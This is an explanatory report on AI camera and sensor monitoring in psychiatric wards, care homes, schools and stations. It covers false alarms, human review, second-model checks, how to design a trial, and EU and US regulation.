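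Stop Oxevision, a campaign by people with experience of psychiatric care, has asked the inquiry to recommend that Essex stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, has said she would make interim recommendations if she found an urgent risk to patients. On 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families asked her to recommend suspending Oxevision across England, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. A suspension would protect patients from intrusion and misplaced trust, but a ward that had cut its night-time checks would need to restore them first.

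### Bathrooms without cameras

Operators of bedroom cameras tend to keep them out of bathrooms, as the Californian dementia homes did. A bathroom camera would record everyone undressed every day to catch a rare emergency. Blurring the video would not help much, because the outline of a body on a toilet is still intimate and the person watching usually knows whose room it is.

Leaving bathrooms out reduces accuracy, because a bedroom camera cannot record a fall behind the bathroom door. Wright and Singh's dementia study, for example, counted only night-time falls in bedrooms. Sensors that don't take ordinary pictures are the obvious alternative, but each misses information that a camera would record.

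| Sensor | What it still reveals | What it may miss | What may set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Presence, movement, breathing | A slow slide to the floor | Sitting down abruptly |
| Floor vibration | Footsteps and the time of each visit | A soft or gradual fall | A dropped bottle, heavy steps |
| Thermal | The outline and posture of a body | A fall behind a glass screen | Bending or crouching |
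| Timer on the door | The length of each visit | Any emergency until time runs out | A long visit |

Radar sends out radio waves and measures how movement changes the frequency of the echo:

frequency shift = 2 × speed ÷ wavelength

When a radar has a wavelength of five millimetres, a person falling at two metres a second shifts its echo by 800 hertz. Sitting down briskly at half a metre a second shifts it by 200 hertz, and sliding down a wall at a fifth of a metre a second shifts it by only 80. Any speed threshold low enough to catch the slide would also flag the person sitting down, so the software has to use other clues, such as whether the body stays close to the floor. Radar does work in the dark and through a thin shower curtain.

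A vibration sensor reveals the least about a person's body, but it also provides the least information about what happened. It measures an impact after the floor has weakened the vibration, so a shampoo bottle that lands nearby can look like a person falling further away. A frail person who holds on to the basin and sinks down slowly may produce hardly any signal.

Thermal sensors keep more of the scene, but in the laboratory test with Gemini 3.8 Flash, making the pictures coarser to protect privacy led to more missed falls. The test did not take place in a bathroom, where hot water warms the surfaces around the body and glass blocks the heat radiation the sensor needs.

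A timer on the door is the simplest design, and its errors are easy to estimate. Suppose that 20 patients each visit the bathroom six times a day, and that one visit in 20 lasts more than ten minutes. The timer then raises six alerts a day, nearly all of them false. If staff shorten the limit to five minutes and one visit in four lasts longer than that, it raises 30 a day. The response to an alert needs as much thought as the sensor, because a nurse who opens the door at once may expose the patient several times a week, while one who knocks and asks whether everything is all right does little harm.

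Sensors without a camera have not yet been shown to be more accurate than cameras. Health Technology Wales looked for evidence on Project X, a room sensor for psychiatric wards that captures no personal images. It found no studies and little information about how the device works.

Cameras are harder to keep away from toilets in prisons, because the bed and the toilet are often in the same cell. Novara Media reports that Oxevision's makers originally marketed it for police and prison use. According to NSUN, the Chief Inspector of Prisons in 2023 found routine use of the system "intrusive and unnecessary".

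## Can a human reviewer or a confidence score catch the errors?

Operators and vendors usually answer complaints about false alarms by saying that a person checks each alarm before anybody acts on it, as the law required in the French trial. This helps only if the reviewer really looks and is willing to disagree with the software, and if the reviewer's decision reaches the people who would otherwise respond.

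### Slow responses and easy agreement

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that needed no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured it in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to study how they responded to bedside monitors, which track signs such as heart rate and contain no camera or language model. About 87 per cent of the clinical alarms in intensive care, and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, so some of the slower nurses may have been busier.

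Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion against one's own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort breast X-rays into standard risk categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A security guard deciding whether somebody is holding a gun has a simpler task than a radiologist reading a mammogram, but usually has less training and a worse picture.

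Reviewers dismiss real events because of alarm fatigue and confirm false ones because of automation bias. Which problem matters more probably depends on the alarm. A nurse who has answered 70 false fall alarms since yesterday will be inclined to dismiss the next one, while a school official who receives an alert about a gun may be afraid to dismiss it.

Even a perfect human reviewer cannot catch events that the software never flagged, and neither can a model that only checks alarms. In January 2025, a student with a handgun killed a 16-year-old girl at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school had gun-detection software from Omnilert. An injured student's lawsuit alleges that the software was running but did not identify the gun before the shooting began (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). No court has ruled on that claim, but if it is true, the reviewers had no alarm to check before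 the shooting began.

### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

The same company's software caused a false alarm nine months later. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and eating crisps. Police officers drove up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found only the crisp packet.

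Omnilert's software searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. It is a conventional detector, and no multimodal model judged Allen's behaviour. The case therefore says nothing about how often a multimodal model would make this mistake, but the later steps could go wrong in the same way with any software. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

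| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

People had reviewed the picture twice by 7.06. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked first and passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner. He added that it still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who was shown the picture by the police, said it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert has not published the picture, so outsiders cannot judge what it looks like. The school system's reviewers reached the right answer in only two minutes.

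Cancelling the alert did not stop the police because it had gone to 15 people at once, and the original remained readable afterwards. The principal opened the original from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that users who zoomed in on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed that message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

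When any recipient can call the police, each additional recipient raises the risk that someone will act on a cancelled alert. If each of 15 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, an invented figure, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 per cent. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. That lowers this risk, but a real alert could go unanswered if the team is unavailable.

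Omnilert expressed regret but said that the process had "functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). The police said they had responded proportionately to the information they had. The school system first said that the principal had followed protocol, then clarified that she should have contacted the central security office, and later retrained its administrators. Two county councillors called for a review. Omnilert's statement is hard to accept as a description of the whole process, because nobody is supposed to respond to a cancelled alert.

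The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and that it had shown no bias because it considers moving objects and not race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. The inspector general's reasoning doesn't rule out unequal error rates, because a detector that has no information about race can still make more errors with dark skin or in poor light. Only a count of false alerts by group would show whether this one does.

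The investigation's figures show that review removes most false alarms. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts it forwarded required a call to the police. For every 10,000 objects flagged, the school system would receive about 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would need the police. Matthews points out that the other alerts were not all errors, because some showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look.

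According to the students' lawsuit, the software put the probability that Allen's packet was a gun at 90 per cent. If that number were a reliable probability, nine in ten alerts with the same score would show a gun. This is hard to reconcile with the rate of under 1 per cent, unless nearly all the other alerts had much lower scores or showed replicas. A reviewer who sees "90 per cent" beside a blurred picture may well give the score too much weight.

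Allen and three other students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the school system from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Omnilert Litigation*). The complaint says that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

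### Two checks in a row

Instead of a person, a second model can check the first one's alarms. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

In the earlier example of a 30-room care home, a model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent raised 72 false alarms a day. Suppose a second model with the same rates reviews every clip, and staff get an alarm only if both models classify the clip as a fall.

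If the models' errors are independent, the second model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 72 clips that the first wrongly flagged, which leaves about 0.7 false alarms a day. Together, the two models catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of falls.

Now suppose that the two models share errors, because both tend to mistake somebody dropping into an armchair for a fall. The second model wrongly flags 30 per cent of the 72 clips, which leaves 22 false alarms a day. The models also tend to miss the same falls, so the second confirms 95 per cent of those the first catches.

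| | One model | Two models, independent errors | Two models, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | 72 | 0.7 | 22 |
| Falls caught per year, out of 54 | 49 | 44 | 46 |
| Correct alarms | 1 in 540 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 170 |

The second model cuts false alarms by a factor of 100 if its errors are independent of the first model's, but only by a factor of about three if the two share errors. Each model has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent in either case, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. The tester has to run both on the same clips and count the errors they share.

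Real models share errors. In the home-video test by Zhao and colleagues, the three best models were each wrong on 21 to 23 per cent of the 1,203 videos. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on the same video about 13 times (0.21 × 0.22 × 0.23 × 1,203), but this happened about 70 times. Some of this overlap may come from debatable labels, such as those for outdoor cats.

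Sending the same request to the same model twice is a weaker check still. It can reveal unstable verdicts, such as those of the bedroom prototype, but it cannot correct a fault in the prompt that affects both answers. Models from different companies probably share fewer errors, and a check that uses different information should share fewer still. A second camera, the half-minute before the clip, or a loudspeaker that asks whether the person is okay could settle a case that another look at the same picture cannot. Human reviewers who look at the same picture can also repeat the software's mistake, as Omnilert's staff did when they examined the image that had triggered the software.

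### ALARM: sending doubtful clips to a person

Disagreement between models can also show which clips a human should review. In *ALARM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a system on this idea and tested it on the same 1,203 home videos. Some of the team work at Wyze.

The five commercial models that Zhao and colleagues tested judge each video in three stages. They describe it, reason about the description to reach a first verdict, and then reconsider that verdict with a list of rules. The system calculates an uncertainty score for each stage and adds them up:

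S = α₁S(description) + α₂S(reasoning) + α₃S(reconsideration)

For the first score, software turns the five descriptions into vectors and measures the similarity of each of the ten pairs. The score measures the part of these similarities that does not fit the way they usually vary together in the training videos. The second score applies a similar method to the written reasoning and estimates how much the reasoning varies with the verdict. The third is the estimated probability that a model will change its verdict after reading the rules, averaged over the five models. The weights α are those that gave the highest accuracy on the training videos.

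The system sends the 5 per cent of videos with the highest S to a person, and the five models decide the rest by majority vote. In the "random" row below, the system instead sends the person 5 per cent of videos chosen at random. The false-positive rates are calculated from the other published figures.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single models with the chain of rules, average | 76.6% | 81.2% | 29% |
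| Five models, random 5% set aside | 81.6% | 86.4% | 24% |
| ALARM, most uncertain 5% set aside | 84.3% | 90.4% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the gain of 7.75 points over the single models. About five of those points remain when the videos are set aside at random rather than by uncertainty score, so they cannot come from the score and probably come mostly from the vote. The score adds 2.7 points, almost entirely by reducing missed events. It hardly changes the false-positive rate, although false alarms are usually the reason for adding a reviewer.

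With this score, a reviewer would nevertheless see mostly videos that the models got wrong. An accuracy of 81.6 per cent across all 1,203 videos means about 221 errors. About 179 of these are in the videos that ALARM decides itself, so the models must have been wrong on roughly 42 of the 60 videos it sets aside. But the reviewer would not see the other 179, about four-fifths of the errors, where the models mostly agree on the wrong answer. Accuracy improved as ALARM set aside more videos, until it was setting aside a quarter of them, and then levelled off.

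No person reviewed the videos that ALARM set aside. The published accuracy covers only the other 95 per cent, and the method relies on a human doing better than the models on the rest. A human may not do better here, because raising the number of videos set aside most affected the ambiguous ones, on which the human annotators had disagreed. A reviewer with the same 20 seconds of footage may also have to guess, although the owner of the house would often know the answer.

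Using three models instead of two raised accuracy by 6 to 8 per cent, but a fourth and fifth added little, and running five models through three stages takes 15 requests for each clip. In the care home, setting aside 5 per cent of the 7,200 daily clips for human review would give staff 360 to check, or one every four minutes. That is more than the 72 false alarms they started with, so a live monitoring system would have to set aside a far smaller share, or apply the score only to clips that a model had already flagged.

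### VESSI: finding moments for an investigator

A reviewer can check an alarm faster, and spot some errors more easily, if the system gives the time of the event that caused it. If the system reports a punch at 14 seconds, for example, the reviewer can play that part of the video. But a model can give the wrong time, as the Qwen model often did in the violence test by Mokhtari and colleagues, and the reviewer could then reject a correct alarm. The reviewer should therefore also be able to play the video before and after that time.

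*VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help police search recordings after a crime. The system takes one frame per second and asks a multimodal model a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it shows fighting. It saves flagged frames with their times so an officer can find them in the original video. The team tested four open models of about seven billion parameters on 950 UCF-Crime videos, with three wordings for each question. Each question named the type of crime the video was labelled with, which an officer would often know too.

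The team also checked 5,909 frames from 65 of the videos by hand:

| Model | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames that it flagged | Videos with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 96% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 99% |

The first two columns of figures are for the hand-checked frames, and the last is for all 950 videos. InstructBLIP flags so much that it hardly narrows the search. Qwen2.5-VL misses three-quarters of the relevant frames, but this matters less in an investigation than in a live alarm system, since one correct frame can lead an investigator to the right part of a recording. On 50 normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" at least once in only about 30 of 1,950 searches.

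Cavasin and colleagues rank the models with their own score, which rewards wide coverage and speed and penalises frequent flags. Qwen2.5-VL comes first. They argue that the score is sound because it ranks the models from lowest to highest false-positive rate. But this is also the order from lowest to highest sensitivity, so the ranking mostly reflects how rarely each model answers "yes".

The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-VL reduced review time by more than 85 per cent. This figure compares the model's running time with the length of the videos, about 23 minutes against 156 for an average crime category. It leaves out the time an officer would need to check the results, and no officer took part in the test. The model flagged about 16 per cent of frames, or some 19,000 in the whole collection. If an officer spent two seconds on each, checking them would take nearly 11 hours, compared with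 34 hours to watch everything. By this rough estimate, the model would still save about two-thirds of the time, and grouping neighbouring frames would save more.

The system is also meant to shorten the list with a confidence score, which is the average probability of the most likely token at each step of the model's answer. Cavasin and colleagues warn that this is not the probability that the answer is correct. They set the threshold at each model's tenth-highest score among its "yes" answers, which leaves only about ten frames per model unless scores are tied. All the published error rates include answers below that threshold, so the study does not show whether confident answers were right more often than doubtful ones.

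Qwen2.5-VL also missed some crimes more often than others. It flagged at least one frame in 87 per cent of the robbery and fighting videos, but in only 33 per cent of the abuse videos and 23 per cent of those labelled as shootings. Some shootings may not be visible in any sampled frame, since a shot is over in an instant. An officer who opened only the flagged recordings would not see the other 77 per cent of the shooting videos.

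## What should a test show before such a system is switched on?

A convincing test shows how many real events the system catches on the operator's own cameras, and how many false alarms staff would have to answer. This section uses the 30-room care home from the earlier example, with 54 falls a year, as the test site. A station could follow the same plan with a different event and different numbers.

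### A trial in one care home

The home first has to write down exactly which event it wants to detect, because "fall" alone is too vague. It might define a fall as a resident ending up on the floor without meaning to, whether by tripping, sliding off the bed or sinking down beside a chair. Kneeling to look for a slipper would not count. A system that misses the fall may never flag the person afterwards, so the home also needs to define a second event, such as anyone being on the floor for more than two minutes.

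The plan also has to state how carers will respond to an alarm, because that determines how much harm an error does. The home can accept more false alarms if a carer speaks through an intercom before going in than if the carer opens the door at once.

The home should set the error rates it will accept before it sees any results. It might allow one false alarm a day across the building and require an alarm within a minute for at least 80 per cent of falls. It should also decide beforehand which footage to exclude and how to treat outages. A fall during an outage should count as a miss, since residents will also fall during outages in normal use. Someone other than the vendor should keep the plan, so that nobody can adjust the limits to fit the results.

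The system then runs on the real cameras and records every result, but staff receive no alerts and carry on with their usual checks. This protects residents from the mistakes of an untested system. It also creates an ethical problem, because a reviewer may open a recent clip and find somebody still on the floor. The plan should tell reviewers to call for help immediately if this happens. The log will still show the system's own result.

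For each clip, the log should include the footage, the exact request, the answer and the model version. The home should also keep some of the footage the event gate discarded, or nobody can find out what the gate missed.

Testers should log staged events before they happen. Junca and Junca found that the session with their nine visible staged falls was missing from the project's records only because the model had reported four of the falls. They then labelled the whole day without looking at the model's other answers. If the model had missed all nine, the session might have stayed in the data as ordinary living, with the nine misses counted as correctly raising no alarm.

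Two people should label the clips independently, without seeing the model's answers and with alarm and no-alarm clips in random order. They should also see at least a minute of footage before and after each clip, because a short clip often leaves out the evidence. They need the option to answer "cannot tell", and the results should include how often they used it.

#### Looking for misses

Reviewers can watch every clip that raised an alarm, but there are too many other clips to watch them all. In four weeks the gate would send about 200,000 clips, and residents would have about four falls. Suppose reviewers watch 2,000 randomly chosen clips that raised no alarm and find no falls. By the zero-count formula used earlier for false alarms, up to 3.69 ÷ 2,000, or 0.18 per cent, of such clips could still show a fall, which is about 370 clips. Reviewers could therefore detect a disastrous failure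 from the sample, but they couldn't distinguish a system that catches all four falls from one that misses them all.

Reviewers will find more misses if they concentrate on the likely places. They could watch every clip in which a simple rule detects a body low in the picture, and all footage from the hour before an incident report or an unplanned visit to a room. They would then add a random sample of the rest:

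estimated misses = misses in the fully reviewed clips + (misses in the random sample ÷ share sampled)

If reviewers sample 1 per cent of the remaining clips, each miss they find adds 100 to the estimate. With so few falls, the estimate would be very rough, so the random sample is mainly a check on whether the rule misses a whole type of fall. Reviewers also need to check the footage that the gate discarded in the same way.

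The results should give false alarms for each room and each day as well as the average, with nights shown separately.

If the system passes, the home can switch on the alerts in a few rooms. This second stage measures what a silent run cannot, such as how long help takes to arrive, how often staff wake somebody unnecessarily, and whether staff cut back their other checks.

### How long the trial has to run

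Suppose the limit is 0.1 false alarms per camera-day. If the system raises none, the home needs 3.69 ÷ 0.1, or about 37 camera-days, to show that the true rate is below the limit. Each false alarm makes the trial longer:

| False alarms observed | Camera-days needed to show a rate below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 |
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 73 |
| 5 | 117 |
| 10 | 184 |

The trial should last several weeks, even though thirty rooms supply 37 camera-days in about 30 hours. A period that short may not include a weekend, a visit from grandchildren or a different night shift.

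A good system can also fail a short trial. If its true rate is 0.05 false alarms per camera-day, half the limit, it has only a 16 per cent chance of getting through 37 camera-days without a false alarm. In four weeks the home collects 840 camera-days, enough to show that the rate is below 0.1 even if the system raises up to 66 false alarms. The same system would raise about 42 and would almost certainly pass.

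However, a rate of 0.1 false alarms per camera per day means three a day in this home and 30 a day at a station with 300 cameras. To show that the rate across the whole home is below one a day, the system could raise no more than 17 false alarms in the four weeks.

These calculations assume that false alarms occur independently. If one resident causes most of them, 840 camera-days contain less information than 840 independent ones would. Junca and Junca had a similar problem in the laboratory, where repeated falls by one person looked alike. They therefore resampled whole recordings instead of single clips, which gave a 95 per cent interval of 62 to 73 per cent around the model's overall sensitivity of 67 per cent. The home could resample whole rooms in the same way.

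Sensitivity takes much longer to measure, because the trial needs real falls. If p is the expected sensitivity and d the margin of error, the approximate number of falls needed for a 95 per cent interval is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The table assumes a sensitivity of 90 per cent and, for comparison, a station where one passenger a month collapses in view of a camera.

| Margin of error | Real events needed | Care home, 54 a year | Station, 12 a year |
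|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 8 months | 3 years |
| ±5 points | 139 | 2.6 years | 11.6 years |

Five similar homes could together reach 139 falls in about six months. A trial can also recruit residents who fall often, as the Japanese trial by Kamo and colleagues did, but its results may not apply to people who fall for other reasons.

The four-week silent run would record about four falls. Even if the system caught all four, its true sensitivity could be as low as 40 per cent. A month is enough to reject a system for raising too many false alarms, but not to show that it catches falls. A home that goes ahead should keep its existing checks and continue counting the falls the system misses.

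### What staged events can replace

A good way to test the equipment is for staff to act out falls in every part of every room, including beside the bed and at the edge of the picture, where the bedroom prototype did badly. Each time, they can check whether the gate opens and the alert reaches the right phone. An afternoon of these tests in each room could reveal such faults before a resident falls there.

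Staged falls cannot replace real falls as a measure of sensitivity, because detectors that do well on staged falls often miss real ones. A poor result in a staged test is a good reason to reject a system, but a good result only justifies continuing the trial.

Staff can also stage harmless acts, such as exercising on the floor, dropping into an armchair or letting a laundry bag fall. This shows which acts set off the alarm but not how often residents do them, so the false-alarm rate still has to be measured during ordinary life. A station looking for abandoned luggage can rely more on staged tests.

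### Why a change calls for a new test

A trial result applies to one combination of model, prompt and camera position. In the bedroom prototype, one sentence in the prompt or a new version of the model changed how many falls the system caught. The way software prepares the picture may also matter. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, Junca and Junca measured a sensitivity of 80 per cent with the standard display, 86 per cent with a smaller one and 73 per cent in greyscale. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the test contained only 140 falls.

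The effect of changing a camera's position is just as hard to predict. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* found that conventional detectors could do much better when moved from one site to another than when moved the opposite way. Multimodal models may lose less accuracy, but if somebody moves the camera so that a bed blocks part of the floor, no model can see that part.

The home can test a new prompt or model version by resending the labelled clips from the trial and comparing the answers. Only the clips whose verdict changes help to decide which version is better. Suppose the new version misses 12 falls that the old one caught, and catches three that the old one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5 per cent of the time, so the home should probably keep the old version. It should also run the clips through the old version twice,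 because some verdicts change even when the prompt and model stay the same.

If a camera is moved, the system needs fresh footage and another silent run, because old clips cannot test the new position. A single moved camera would need 37 days without a false alarm to show a rate below 0.1 a day. The operator also needs control over updates, because if the provider can replace the model without notice, the trial result may no longer apply and no one at the home would know.

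### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has no single category for behaviour detection, and its strictest rules depend on what the system infers and from what data. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include posture, gait and other movements. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions, and detecting an obvious gesture counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention.

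The table applies the draft and the examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page. The draft is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

| What the system does | Probable class under the Act's biometric rules |
|---|---|
| Reports that somebody is on the floor | Not emotion recognition |
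| Detects people on railway tracks with thermal cameras | Not biometric identification |
| Flags an "aggressive posture" or an angry crowd | Emotion recognition, high-risk |
| Infers illness from the way a patient walks | Biometric categorisation, high-risk |
| Matches passers-by with a database of faces | Remote biometric identification, high-risk or banned |

The first row is an inference, because the examples do not mention falls. It also means that two products for the same care home could belong to different classes. A fall alarm would avoid the biometric rules, but software that predicts falls by diagnosing a disorder from a resident's gait probably would not.

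It is also hard to tell whether some station software counts as emotion recognition. Software that reports raised arms detects a gesture, but it might count as emotion recognition in an EU station if the operator treats raised arms as a sign of aggression, as TfL did in London. An alarm for people who stay on a platform for a long time uses only their location. It could be high-risk if it also analysed their movements to infer that they intended to jump.

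The Act also lists as high-risk certain systems that monitor workers' behaviour or dispatch emergency services, so a care-home camera that rates the carers too could come under the strict rules.

As of December 2026, most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

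Some of the EU AI Act's rules already apply. Since February 2025, it has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Since August 2026, operators of emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use, except for some lawful uses against crime. Operators must also help their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge.

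When the Act's high-risk rules take effect, makers will have to test their systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, and state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Those instructions will also go into a public database for most of the biometric uses, but not for law enforcement. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no maximum number of false alarms. These requirements do not apply to a fall alarm that is not high-risk.

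### Data protection and medical devices

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an operator must carry out a data-protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Large-scale monitoring of a public area, such as a station, and large-scale processing of health data always require one. A care home with cameras in bedrooms will normally need one also. A silent trial processes residents' images even though its alerts are not yet live, so the operator must carry out the assessment before the trial begins.

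The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The operator must review the assessment when the risk changes, as it may with a new camera position or model. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the operator must consult the regulator before switching the system on. The UK has kept much the same rules, while the United States has no general federal equivalent for private operators.

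The GDPR does not prescribe an error rate for the data-protection assessment, but without one an operator can hardly show that a bedroom camera is necessary, because a camera that misses most falls intrudes on residents for little benefit. From December 2027, EU law also requires public bodies and some private providers of public services to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, and lets them reuse parts of the data-protection assessment.

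Whether a monitoring system is also a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker claims for it. Software sold to measure a patient's pulse will usually count as one, but software sold only to alert a carer when someone is on the floor may not.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger. Both classes require clinical evidence and an assessment by an outside body. The need for an outside assessment generally makes AI in the product high-risk under the AI Act. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also require outside assessment of devices that monitor vital processes.

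In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration created a class for software that measures pulse or breathing through a camera, after an application from Oxevision's maker. It requires clinical data for such products. A simple alarm under the mattress that goes off when a patient leaves the bed is in the lowest class, and makers can sell it without prior review. For devices that need clearance, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness requires a new application, unless the agency has already approved a plan for such changes. This rule comes close to requiring the retesting that a new model version needs, but it does not apply when a nurse moves the camera.

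None of these rules sets a maximum number of false alarms per camera-day, or requires a care home or station to publish the number it measured on its own cameras. They also don't require an operator to look for missed events in footage that triggered no alarm. France's law required a public evaluation of its trial, but even that produced no figure for sensitivity.

A buyer can instead put these requirements into the contract, which could guarantee access to the full log, fix the model version, require notice of every change, and let the operator cancel if the system fails to meet the agreed limits on the operator's own cameras. If a vendor refuses to allow a silent trial on those terms, the buyer has good reason to consider other vendors.
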